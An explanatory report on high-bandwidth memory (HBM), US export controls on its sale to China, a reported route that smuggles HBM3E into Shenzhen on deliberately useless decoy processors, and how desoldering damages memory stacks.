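# Why smuggled HBM3E memory is valuable to Chinese AI chip makers

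## What high-bandwidth memory is and who makes it

Buyers in China reportedly pay about $4,000 for a unit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that entered the country attached to an unwanted processor. *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (The Information, November 2026), which relies heavily on anonymous sources, attributes the price to a Shenzhen chip broker. The Next Web relayed this in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) but had not verified it independently.

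HBM is the memory that sits beside the processor in most of the chips that train and run large AI models. Manufacturers build it from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory in laptops and phones, but they stack the pieces of silicon on top of one another and connect them to the processor through a thousand or more short wires. Each finished unit is called a stack, and the $4,000 price is for one stack. The stacks go into an AI accelerator, which is a package, or finished assembly, that holds one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and usually several stacks of HBM on a shared base. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

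HBM predates the AI boom. In 1994 William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the phrase "memory wall" for the increasingly obvious problem that processors were speeding up much faster than memory. AMD began working on a solution in the 2000s, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and its partner SK hynix produced the first HBM in December 2013. The first product to use it, in 2015, was an AMD graphics chip mainly for video games. Nvidia announced the Tesla P100, a data-centre processor with HBM, in 2016. As AI models grew, HBM became almost essential in high-end accelerators, because the rate at which data reaches the logic dies often limits how much work they can do.

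### Inside a stack

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. In an ordinary computer, the DRAM dies sit in separate packages, and a circuit board carries data between them and the processor over fairly narrow channels. An HBM maker instead stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die, which manages the traffic between them and the processor beside it. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) counts the base die as a layer, for a total of nine or thirteen.

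Data, commands and power travel up and down the stack through thousands of through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that run through the whole thickness of a die. To make them, a memory factory etches holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal, then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away the back until the metal shows. It also adds tiny metal contacts called bumps to both faces. The top die has nothing above it, so it needs no vias and only one set of bumps. The maker leaves it much thicker than the others so that it can withstand later handling.

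The vias take up room that could have held data. Patel and colleagues put the density of SK hynix's HBM3, which entered production in 2022, at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DDR4 dies. At HBM3's density, a 16-gigabit die would cover about 100 square millimetres, so a stack would be roughly a centimetre on each side.

Bonding the layers requires precision because the vias are about 40 micrometres apart, and the machine must place each die to within a few micrometres or better. SK hynix forms all the joints in a stack in one heating step and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound, whereas Samsung and Micron press and heat the layers one at a time with a film between them. With either method, the risk of failure grows with each bond. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with eight bonds comes out intact about 92% of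 the time and a stack with twelve about 89%. Patel and colleagues, who use this as a deliberately crude model, give 87% rather than 89% for the taller stack. They add that real yields fall faster than the model implies because small flaws accumulate with height. They also think that makers lose more yield at the wafer stage than in stacking. Power reaches the top of the stack through the vias, so a die that cannot pass enough of it upward is unusable even if it is placed accurately.

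Height is also a constraint, because a stack has to be level with the logic die beside it. The industry standard long limited stacks to 720 micrometres, and makers fit twelve DRAM dies within that limit by thinning each die and narrowing the gaps. Thin dies warp and break more easily, which causes problems in manufacturing and bigger ones for anyone who later tries to remove a stack from a package. The standard has since risen to 775 micrometres, the normal thickness of a silicon wafer.

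An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the logic die, plus others for power and control. Neither a circuit board nor the ordinary base of a chip package can hold wiring that fine, so packaging firms set the stacks and logic dies side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that contains only dense copper wiring. The wires have to be short to save time and energy, so each stack must sit right against the edge of the logic die. Two of the die's four edges carry the accelerator's links to the outside, which leaves only two for memory, and this lack of space is the main reason manufacturers stack memory dies vertically.

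High-bandwidth memory gets its bandwidth from the large number of these wires. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, and for one stack it is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. SK hynix's HBM2E, an earlier generation, has 1,024 connections running at 3.6 gigabits per second each, for a total of 3,686 gigabits per second. At eight bits to a byte, that is 460.8 gigabytes per second, or 0.46 terabytes per second (TB/s) (SK hynix, 2020). A standard DDR5 memory module with 64 data lines running at 6.4 gigabits per second each delivers about 0.05 TB/s. An HBM3 stack runs its lines at the same speed but has sixteen times as many, so it delivers sixteen times as much data per second.

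### Why a stack is a product in its own right

Memory and logic chips are made in different factories. A DRAM process has to produce billions of cells that each hold a small electric charge, while a logic process is designed to make fast, densely packed transistors, and few companies are good at both. Joining the two late in production also saves money. Memory makers test their stacks before shipping them, so that a faulty stack does not ruin a package containing expensive logic. The trade term for a stack that passes is "known good stack die".

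An accelerator can therefore combine parts from companies that have little to do with one another. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC next to HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. Some customers buy the memory directly from its makers. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon does this for its own accelerators because it is cheaper than buying through the firms that help design the chips.

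Between the memory factory and the packaging line, a stack is a small, tested, finished component with a market price and no processor attached, and governments can regulate it at that stage. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, restricted the sale of HBM to China. AI Frontiers points out that such a rule is possible only because manufacturers make the memory separately and attach it afterwards. Smugglers depend on the same fact, because a stack soldered into a package is still a separate part that enough heat will loosen.

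A common standard makes HBM stacks easier to trade. JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, specifies the number of connections and how they behave, so a company that designs an accelerator around one generation of HBM can in principle buy from any maker of that generation. In practice, large customers test each maker's stacks at length before accepting them, and a stack that passes one customer's tests may be delayed in another's.

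### From HBM2E to HBM4

Each generation has been faster than the one before, and most have been larger. The table lists the sizes that makers have sold in volume, which are smaller than the maximums in the standards. For instance, the HBM3 standard that JEDEC published in January 2022 allows stacks of up to 64 GB, but the first HBM3 stacks sold held 16 GB.

| Generation | Typical capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Data connections | First volume production |
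|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 16 GB | 0.46 TB/s | 1,024 | 2020 |
| HBM3 | 16 or 24 GB | 0.82 TB/s | 1,024 | 2022 |
| HBM3E | 24 or 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 1,024 | 2024 |
| HBM4 | 24 to 36 GB | 2.0 TB/s in the standard, up to 3.3 TB/s from Samsung | 2,048 | 2026 |

The HBM2E row follows SK hynix's announcement; Samsung announced its first version at a slightly lower 0.41 TB/s. For HBM3, Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Kicks Off HBM3 Mass Production, Ships to Nvidia* gives the same 819 GB/s as the standard, from eight 2 GB dies, and mentions a 24 GB version with twelve. Micron (2024) announced volume production of HBM3E in February of that year, with 24 GB in eight layers and more than 1.2 TB/s, and promised samples of a twelve-layer, 36 GB version for March. *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E* (Shilov, 2024) reports that SK hynix followed in March at 1.18 TB/s.

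Before HBM4, the gains in bandwidth had come from running the same 1,024 connections faster. HBM4 doubled the number of connections to 2,048. The standard, which JEDEC released in April 2025, allows up to 8 gigabits per second on each connection, or 2 TB/s in total. Samsung (2026) began the first mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 and claims a maximum bandwidth of 3.3 TB/s. That maximum requires 13 gigabits per second per connection. At 11.7 gigabits per second, which Samsung calls the product's consistent speed, the bandwidth is 3.0 TB/s.

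Accelerators do not always use all the bandwidth a stack can deliver. Nvidia's GB200 has 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. If that is spread evenly over eight stacks, each supplies 24 GB and about 1 TB/s, which is somewhat less bandwidth than the makers advertise for HBM3E.

As the table shows, a 24 GB stack of HBM3E holds 50% more data than a stack of HBM2E and delivers about two and a half times the bandwidth from the same position at the edge of a logic die. The reported price of $4,000 is for a part that is no longer the newest memory on sale, since the leading manufacturers have already begun to replace it.

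### The makers

Three companies control 97% of the world's HBM wafer production, on the count that AI Frontiers gave in February 2026: SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, of Boise, Idaho. SK hynix has led for most of the technology's life, but its lead has shrunk quickly. Figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, which 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, reported in September, put its share of HBM revenue at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% over the same year, with most of the rise in the last three months, and Micron had 18%. (The three add up to 101% because of rounding.)

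Samsung may since have moved ahead. The brokerage Bernstein estimated its third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The estimate is indirect, based on Korean export statistics for the regions where each company produces or packages its memory. Problems with SK hynix's HBM4 may be the cause. The research firm TrendForce said in June that trouble with the memory's data signals had delayed customers' approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter. South Korean factories supply most of the world's HBM. Samsung and SK hynix together took about five sixths of the revenue in the second quarter, and smugglers reportedly carry their memory into China.

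Three Chinese companies matter most. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, is the country's leading designer of AI chips and sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips others design, and Huawei relies on it for logic dies. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's largest memory maker and the country's main hope for domestic HBM. It has begun producing HBM, but not yet in the quantities Huawei needs.

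In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT took 9% of the world's revenue from DRAM of all kinds, behind Samsung with 38%, SK hynix with 29% and Micron with 21%, according to the Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint's HBM ranking for the previous quarter shows no share for any company other than the three foreign makers. China can evidently make DRAM dies in bulk, but HBM also requires vias, thinning and bonding. Patel and colleagues name the tools for making the vias as the main bottleneck when a manufacturer converts ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

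## The reported route from South Korea to Shenzhen

Since the end of 2024, Samsung and SK hynix have needed a US licence to sell HBM to China, and BIS normally refuses one if the buyer is Chinese. Smugglers told The Information that they avoid this requirement by attaching the memory to a processor before it leaves for Hong Kong. The method depends on a technical note in the US regulations, and it may not be as legal as some press coverage suggests.

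### The December 2024 rule

The restriction comes from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with its HBM provisions, and Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. BIS already controlled powerful AI chips under entry 3A090 of its control list, and the rule added memory to that entry. BIS said it did this because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and because a fast processor cannot reach its full speed without fast memory.

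BIS tests memory by its "memory bandwidth density", which is the bandwidth of a stack or package in gigabytes per second (GB/s) divided by its area in square millimetres. HBM with a density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence. One HBM3E stack from Micron delivers more than 1,200 GB/s over an area of about 100 square millimetres, so its density is about 12, six times the limit.

BIS used density rather than bandwidth so that chip designers could not escape the control by fitting many small stacks in place of a few large ones. The control also applies to any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), describes the rule as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E,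 which is slightly misleading because HBM2E is over the limit too. SK hynix's version, at 460.8 GB/s, has a density of about 4.6 GB/s per square millimetre if its area is also 100 square millimetres.

Memory with a bandwidth below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre can qualify for an exception. For a stack of 100 square millimetres, that means less than 330 GB/s, so neither HBM3E nor HBM2E qualifies. The exception's conditions are meant to prevent diversion. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the site that will package it. BIS barred distributors from using the exception because it thought they posed a greater risk of diversion. Unless the packaging site belongs to a company from the United States or a listed partner country, it must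 return the finished packages to the exporter, who must check that they contain as many stacks as were sent out. The exporter must explain any discrepancy of more than 1% before shipping again, or report it to BIS within 60 days.

Samsung and SK hynix make their memory outside the United States, but under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools. Foreign-made stacks that meet the criteria of one of these rules came under US control when BIS added HBM to entry 3A090, according to the law firm Covington's guide *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024).

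Exporters need the licence for shipments to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and that it will approve them for other foreign companies operating there. A seller also needs a licence for HBM sent to any other country if it knows, or has reason to know, that the memory is for a Chinese company. Otherwise, the HBM control does not apply to a delivery from South Korea to, say, a packaging firm in Taiwan. The first stage of the reported route is therefore a kind of sale that memory makers routinely and legally make.

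### Memory attached to a processor

These restrictions apply to HBM as a separate product. BIS reasoned that its existing controls on accelerators' processing power were enough to cover memory built into them. A technical note therefore exempts packages that combine memory with a logic die, but only "where the dominant function" of the package is processing.

A package that meets this description falls under the limits for processors instead. The main limit is on "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, the main threshold. A second measure divides the score by the area of the most advanced logic dies. Memory has no effect on either figure, so a package with a very weak processor scores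 low no matter how good its HBM is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) revised the processor part of entry 3A090 in January 2025, but press accounts from November 2026 still treat the exclusion as in force.

BIS export controls still cover HBM that its maker has permanently attached to a logic die serving only as its control interface, so a stack on a simple controller does not pass as a processor. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* says BIS anticipated this disguise but made no provision for a processor deliberately designed to be useless.

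The underlying problem is that the BIS rule assumes memory stays in a package once a manufacturer has put it there. BIS denied HBM two of the licence exceptions open to some processors because buyers could divert loose stacks into AI chips. It said this concern goes away once the memory is part of another product, since exporters must follow the controls on that product. A temporary general licence in the same rule, valid until 31 December 2026, similarly allows HBM shipped under it to end up in any country if it is inside a product that the licence does not list. Exporters who use the exception for slow memory must count the stacks that go into packages, but the rule has no equivalent check on whether anyone later removes them.

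A loose stack of HBM3E is as restricted in Hong Kong as it is in Shenzhen, so smugglers need a packaging firm to attach the processor before the goods arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) took the territory off the agency's list of destinations in December 2020. According to Barr's *BIS Removes Hong Kong as a 'Separate Destination' under the EAR* (2020), the entry for China now governs licence requirements for Hong Kong. Hong Kong still has its own customs service and a guarded border with the mainland, which adds a second crossing to the journey.

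### From the design firm to the workshop

The Information published its report on 2 November 2026, after speaking to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the company's supply chain. It described the use of decoy processors as a technique that had begun to catch on. (A decoy processor here is a weak processor that a firm packages with HBM so that the whole thing can leave the country as an ordinary processor.)

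One of the smugglers owns a chip design firm. TechRadar, which takes some of these details from Wccftech, describes him as a man in his 40s who speaks Chinese and Korean and has a background in the South Korean chip industry. His firm's processors are too weak for any data centre to buy, but they give the firm a reason to order advanced HBM in volume.

Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia then mount the processor and the Samsung or SK hynix memory on a shared base. The press accounts do not name these firms. The firms may not know they are part of a smuggling route, since they routinely join HBM to other companies' logic dies, and many customers order chips that never sell.

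The finished packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for a processor. An exporter of controlled HBM has to state the memory's classification on the commercial invoice, which would alert a freight company or customs officer further along the route, but the papers for a decoy package describe a cheap processor.

Couriers and cross-border commuters carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops in Shenzhen heat each package until the solder softens, lift off the memory stacks and throw the processor away. Many stacks crack or warp, but a working one sells for about $4,000, which apparently keeps the trade worthwhile.

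The buyers are mainly Huawei's customers, according to *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026), a Korean account of the report. The Information's sources said Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory. Accelerators normally come with their HBM already installed, but Huawei cannot buy this memory from the Korean companies, so it reportedly asked some of these customers to find their own. If this is accurate, Huawei has passed part of its supply problem and some of the legal risk on to its customers.

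Not everyone in the trade considers it smuggling. A broker in their twenties, the source of the $4,000 price, told The Information that they were contributing to the motherland. The smuggler who orders memory from South Korea said that several other people now use his route, and he worries that the authorities will find it more easily as the number grows. He expects both South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement, and plans to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

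### Are the exports legal?

Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes the packages as legal exports and asks whether it counts as smuggling "if it's technically legal". This largely accepts the smugglers' own reading of the regulations, which the text of the rule supports less than the article suggests.

The exclusion applies only if processing is the package's dominant function. TechRadar finds that hard to argue because almost all of the package's value is in its memory. Other reported facts also suggest that processing is not the dominant function: the firm designed the processor for a market that does not exist, the final buyer is paying for the HBM, and the workshop discards everything else.

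An exporter could argue that a slow processor with very fast memory is still a processor, because the rule does not define "dominant function" and the note does not mention value or the buyer's intentions. On this view, a circuit's function is whatever it does when someone switches it on, so the processor would at least have to work. The argument fits poorly with BIS's treatment of HBM on a control interface, which considered the purpose of the logic as well as its presence. It would also let anyone use a cheap piece of silicon to defeat the control's stated purpose, which was to prevent China from making advanced AI chips with imported HBM. The press accounts cite no decision by BIS or a court on the point, so the exporter can claim only that the question is open.

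What each company knew also matters. BIS expects exporters to watch for red flags, which are signs that goods may be headed for an improper user, use or destination. A packaging firm may be able to say it saw nothing unusual in an order, but the owner of the design firm could hardly say the same, given what he told The Information.

The rule requires a licence for transfers of HBM within China as well as for exports to it. BIS defines such a transfer as a change of end use or end user. Once a technician removes a stack from its package, it is again a separate piece of HBM3E. Selling it to one of Huawei's customers would therefore appear to need a licence that BIS would refuse by default, even if the shipment to Hong Kong had been lawful. US officials have little power to enforce this requirement against a workshop in Shenzhen.

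Smugglers can be prosecuted under Hong Kong law for taking undeclared chips across the border. Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reports that in July 2026 customs officers at the Shenzhen Bay checkpoint found about 225,000 chips in a private car leaving for the mainland. They arrested the driver and a passenger, who jointly faced one charge of attempting to export unmanifested cargo. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison and a fine of HK$2 million. Couriers who carry undeclared decoy packages over the border seem to run the same risk, regardless of how US law treats the contents.

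The chips in the car were almost certainly not HBM, because customs valued them at HK$6.25 million (about $790,000), or roughly $3.50 each. At $4,000 a stack, the same amount would buy about 200 stacks of HBM. The seizure shows that officers do catch people moving chips across this border by car, but a load of HBM worth as much would be far smaller and presumably easier to miss.

The argument that the trade is legal applies to only one stage, the export to Hong Kong, and depends on a generous reading of two words in the technical note.

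### CoAsia and Faraday

Other people had reportedly used the same method almost two years earlier. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis described a supply chain that began with CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China. As TechRadar retells it, CoAsia sent HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design services company. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL combine the memory with a cheap logic die made on a fairly old 16-nanometre process. The packages then went to China, where, according to SemiAnalysis, someone could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis argued that the arrangement exploited a ban that applied only to "raw HBM packages".

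Faraday denied breaking any export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times* that nobody could recover an HBM unit by desoldering it, which conflicts with accounts from The Information's sources. If Wang was right, the packages could not have served the purpose SemiAnalysis alleged.

SemiAnalysis's 2025 account named the companies involved and concerned HBM2E. That memory came through a distributor, the type of intermediary that BIS had excluded from its exception for slower HBM. The Information's 2026 account concerns the much faster HBM3E and does not name the smuggler or his packaging firms. He has his own design firm, which makes his orders look like those of an ordinary customer. The packaging also seems to have spread from Taiwan to South Korea and Southeast Asia.

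By September 2025 SemiAnalysis thought the CoAsia and Faraday trade was over, because revenue figures had returned to normal. Patel and colleagues credited their own disclosures, made privately in late January 2025 and publicly later, with stopping it. They also warned that there could be other sources of smuggled HBM. In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported SemiAnalysis's judgement that the breach was contained, but thought it likely that people would try similar schemes or were already doing so, because foreign HBM was much better and more plentiful than China's own.

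If a company's sales rise sharply when a suspicious trade begins and fall back after its exposure, the trade has probably stopped at that company. Its revenue figures cannot show whether another company has taken up the trade, especially if that company is private and publishes no accounts. The November 2026 report therefore does not contradict SemiAnalysis's finding about CoAsia and Faraday, but it suggests that "contained" was too optimistic a description of the method as a whole.

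### How much the evidence supports

Nearly everything published about the 2026 route comes from The Information. Stan, 서, TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, all retell its report, so their agreement doesn't make it more reliable. TechRadar criticizes the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information acknowledged that the full extent of the trade was unclear.

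The sources had first-hand knowledge, if they were who they said they were. They also came from different parts of the chain: people who move the memory, people who buy Huawei's chips and people who know its suppliers. But a broker benefits when customers believe the going price is high, and a smuggler may exaggerate how well his scheme works. The smuggler is more believable when he talks about growing competition and his plans to get out, since neither makes his business look better.

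Other material makes the route plausible. The regulations contain an exclusion for packaged memory, which would let a weak processor through if officials accepted that processing was the dominant function. SemiAnalysis described the same method in 2025, naming companies and giving financial figures, well before The Information's smuggler gave his account. However, Faraday's denial means this precedent is disputed.

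Teardowns provide limited evidence of smuggling. Chinese companies bought a great deal of foreign HBM before the controls took effect, and that stock is enough to explain the Samsung and SK hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C. A teardown that found Korean HBM3E made in 2025 or 2026 would be much stronger evidence of recent smuggling, but it would not show which route the memory had taken. To establish the route, investigators would need something like a seized package, a discarded decoy processor or the shipping records of a firm that made the decoys.

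The lack of any publicly known seizure of HBM could mean that the trade is small or that the packages are hard to recognise, as their makers intend. There is good reason to think that some people are bringing in HBM this way, but this reporting gives almost no basis for estimating how much.

### The memory makers and the governments

Samsung and SK hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since US restrictions took effect in 2020. These statements are compatible with the report, which does not accuse either company of knowingly selling to smugglers. A memory maker can follow the rules as it understands them and deliver stacks to a packaging firm in Taiwan for a design company with a genuine processor, and the stacks can still end up in Shenzhen. SK hynix's statement concerns its own sales, and the SK hynix memory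 in the Ascend 910C shows that its products can reach Huawei's chips by other means.

The Information warned that the two companies could nonetheless come under US scrutiny if their memory appeared in Chinese AI chips. TSMC faced such scrutiny after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, as both 서 and 한 recount. The US government investigated and then ordered TSMC to stop all exports of AI chips to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls.

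TSMC's experience gives Samsung and SK hynix a reason to check their customers more closely than the HBM rule requires. A memory maker knows how many stacks a design firm has ordered, and it could ask who is buying the finished processors and how many. A company that keeps ordering HBM3E for a product with no visible buyers should stand out, although a smuggler could presumably invent buyers.

Before The Information's report appeared, AI Frontiers had called on BIS to issue red-flag guidance telling chipmakers, packaging firms and other suppliers to watch for orders in which HBM would be easy to remove after export. It also called for an investigation into whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly supplied Chinese buyers through lightly assembled products. The guidance would be most useful at packaging firms, because their engineers see both the memory and the processor and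 can tell when the pairing makes no sense. It would also make it harder for those firms to claim later that they had noticed nothing odd.

Another proposal is to reward whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner first introduced in April 2025, would let people report export violations anonymously and pay them from the resulting penalties. This seems well suited to a trade in which the paperwork looks normal, because a border official can learn little from an invoice for processors, whereas an employee of the design firm may know exactly what the processors are for. It is also mildly encouraging that several insiders talked to a journalist without being paid.

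Both measures would need staff to follow up on reports. AI Frontiers supported a budget of $303 million for BIS, 60% more than it had, which implies an existing budget of about $190 million. Patel and colleagues placed more emphasis on cooperation with South Korea, because the memory comes from there and Samsung has historically sold a lot of it to China. BIS could also rewrite the technical note to define "dominant function", or to exclude packages whose memory is far out of proportion to their processing power. That would address the decoys most directly, but the agency would have to avoid catching legitimate chips that have modest processors and need fast memory.

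Neither the US nor the South Korean government appears to have responded publicly to the HBM report by early December 2026. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on chip smuggling on 16 November, but it concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia products. Such cases can take years. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected the company's premises in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026. The departments also said prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

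오 (2026), in *관세청, 7703억 규모 무역안보 침해 범죄 적발...5개월 만에 최대*, reported that South Korean customs uncovered trade-security offences worth 770.3 billion won in the first five months of 2026, more than the 655.6 billion won for all of 2025. More than two thirds of the 2026 total came from 20 cases in which exporters had passed foreign goods off as Korean. The smuggled HBM is Korean, so an inspection for false origin labels would not catch it.

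## What removal does to a memory stack

A recovered stack is an HBM stack taken out of one package for use in another. It is probably worse than a new one, but nobody has published measurements of how much worse. Research on HBM packaging does explain why workshops would ruin many stacks and why some of the others might fail later.

### How a stack is attached

Solder joins the layers of a stack to one another and the stack to the package. Up to HBM3E, makers have mostly connected the dies with microbumps, which are tiny solder contacts, as Do, Wee and colleagues explain in *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* (2026), a peer-reviewed survey of how heat and stress damage this memory. More microbumps on the underside connect the stack to its base. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes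 imitation HBM stacks built for inspection tests. Their bumps were 20 micrometres wide, with centres 40 micrometres apart, on dies 50 micrometres thick.

Underfill, usually an epoxy resin full of fine mineral particles, fills the gaps between the bumps and sets hard. It glues the two surfaces together and spreads strain across the whole layer, so the solder bears less of it. A moulding compound protects the outside of the stack.

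Cured epoxy helps a package last for years, but it also makes the package hard to take apart. Unlike solder, it doesn't melt when reheated, so a stack may stay stuck after its solder has softened. Any force that breaks the epoxy also acts on the thin, brittle silicon.

An HBM3E stack is less than a millimetre tall, so the heat a workshop uses to free it also reaches the joints inside, which need to stay intact. A twelve-layer stack has twelve sets of these joints, counting those to the base die.

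### How heat and force cause damage

Most of the trouble comes from materials expanding by different amounts when heated. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree of warming, while the organic boards under many chip packages expand by 14 to 24, according to *Recent Advances in Performance-Driven Multiscale Strategies for Epoxy-Based Underfill Materials*. Because the board expands five to nine times as much as the silicon fixed to it, the package bends. In *Floorplet*'s (2023) model of packages with several dies, the bending is proportional to both the mismatch in expansion and the temperature change. Enough bending can crack the dies or the board.

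Inside the stack, every die is silicon and expands at the same rate, so the strain comes from the copper, solder and epoxy between and within the dies. A sound assembly can tolerate much of this strain. *Effect of Wafer Level Underfill on the Microbump Reliability* found that, when thin stacked chips were repeatedly heated and cooled, a chip 50 micrometres thick bent by at most about 0.32 micrometres, near the outermost bump. That is less than 2% of the width of the bumps in the imitation stacks. Removal is much rougher than such tests, which change the temperature in a controlled way and involve no pulling on the chip.

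한 writes that a stack can deform or crack if a technician heats it too quickly or keeps it too hot for too long, which is consistent with packaging research. The epoxy filler between the dies conducts heat far less well than silicon, so the middle of the stack warms more slowly than the outside. When the stack is heated quickly, neighbouring parts are at different temperatures and expand by different amounts. The copper in the through-silicon vias also expands more than the silicon around it. According to Do and colleagues, this stresses the via walls and, over repeated heating, can lead to cracks and separation between layers.

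During long exposure to heat, tin and copper in the solder joints react to form brittle compounds, which take up a larger share of the joint as bumps get smaller. If too much of the joint turns into these compounds, it can fracture or carry current poorly. The solder in a reused stack has been heated at least three times: when the maker assembled the stack or a packaging firm first attached it, when a workshop removed it, and when someone attached it again.

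Another common kind of damage is delamination, in which bonded layers separate. *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging* lists contamination, mechanical loads and sudden temperature changes as causes of delamination in underfill. A crude removal could easily involve all three. The damage can spread, because a loose layer makes the stack less stiff, so it bends more and the layers separate further.

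The effect on the memory depends on what breaks. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) classifies faults in stacked memory by size, from a single bit to rows, columns, whole banks of cells, and the vias and links that carry data out of the stack. A small crack might disable a few cells, which a memory controller may be able to work around, but a broken via or link can cut off undamaged cells.

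Some damage would show up only at full speed. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) lists a speed of 8.0 to 9.8 gigabits per second for each data connection in an HBM3E stack. A cracked joint may still conduct, but too poorly for signals that fast. If a recovered stack were dependable only at 6.4 gigabits per second, it would keep its full capacity but deliver about 0.82 TB/s, the same bandwidth as the previous generation, HBM3.

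### Can anyone recover a working stack?

TechRadar quotes Faraday's president, Steve Wang, as telling the *Taipei Times* in 2025 that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." The Information's sources, however, describe workshops that recover HBM this way, though with heavy losses. TechRadar also cites a *Seoul Economic Daily* report that failure rates are high, but gives no number.

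Each side has a commercial interest in its answer. Wang's position is reasonable for an ordinary HBM package, which contains a lot of glue, solder and fragile silicon. But "impossible" is a strong claim, and a single stack that still worked after removal would disprove it. The packaging literature describes damage that varies in degree, and it doesn't imply that every stack must fail.

Laboratory teardowns show that analysts can reach a memory stack in a finished package, but not that a workshop can remove one that still works. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a 36 GB Micron HBM3E stack used in an Nvidia product, from its connection to the interposer up through all twelve DRAM dies. Analysts can cut a stack to pieces for this kind of study because nobody needs the memory afterwards.

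The two accounts could both be roughly right if the smugglers' packages are unusual. AI Frontiers says that in late 2024 and early 2025 several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM only loosely to very simple processors, so that the memory would be easy to extract in China. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) had earlier made a similar claim about HBM2E, that the companies used techniques to make removal very easy. They introduced it with "we think", so it should be treated as an inference by informed analysts rather than an observation.

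The inference makes engineering sense. The joints in a normal accelerator have to survive years of heating and cooling, but those in a decoy processor, which will never run in a data centre, only have to last until the package reaches Shenzhen. A design firm that specifies the package could therefore choose much weaker joints, which would make removing the memory less destructive. Wang's statement would then be reasonable for ordinary packages, but not for Faraday's own if SemiAnalysis was right about how Faraday's supplier assembled them.

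The explanation fits the 2026 route less clearly, because so many stacks reportedly crack or warp, which would be odd if those packages came apart easily. The packaging firms may build them in the usual way. The smuggler's suppliers may not know what the orders are for, so a request for unusually weak joints could make them suspicious. HBM3E may also be harder to remove intact than HBM2E. Do and colleagues report that problems with voids and warping have worsened as makers have added layers and moved the bumps closer together.

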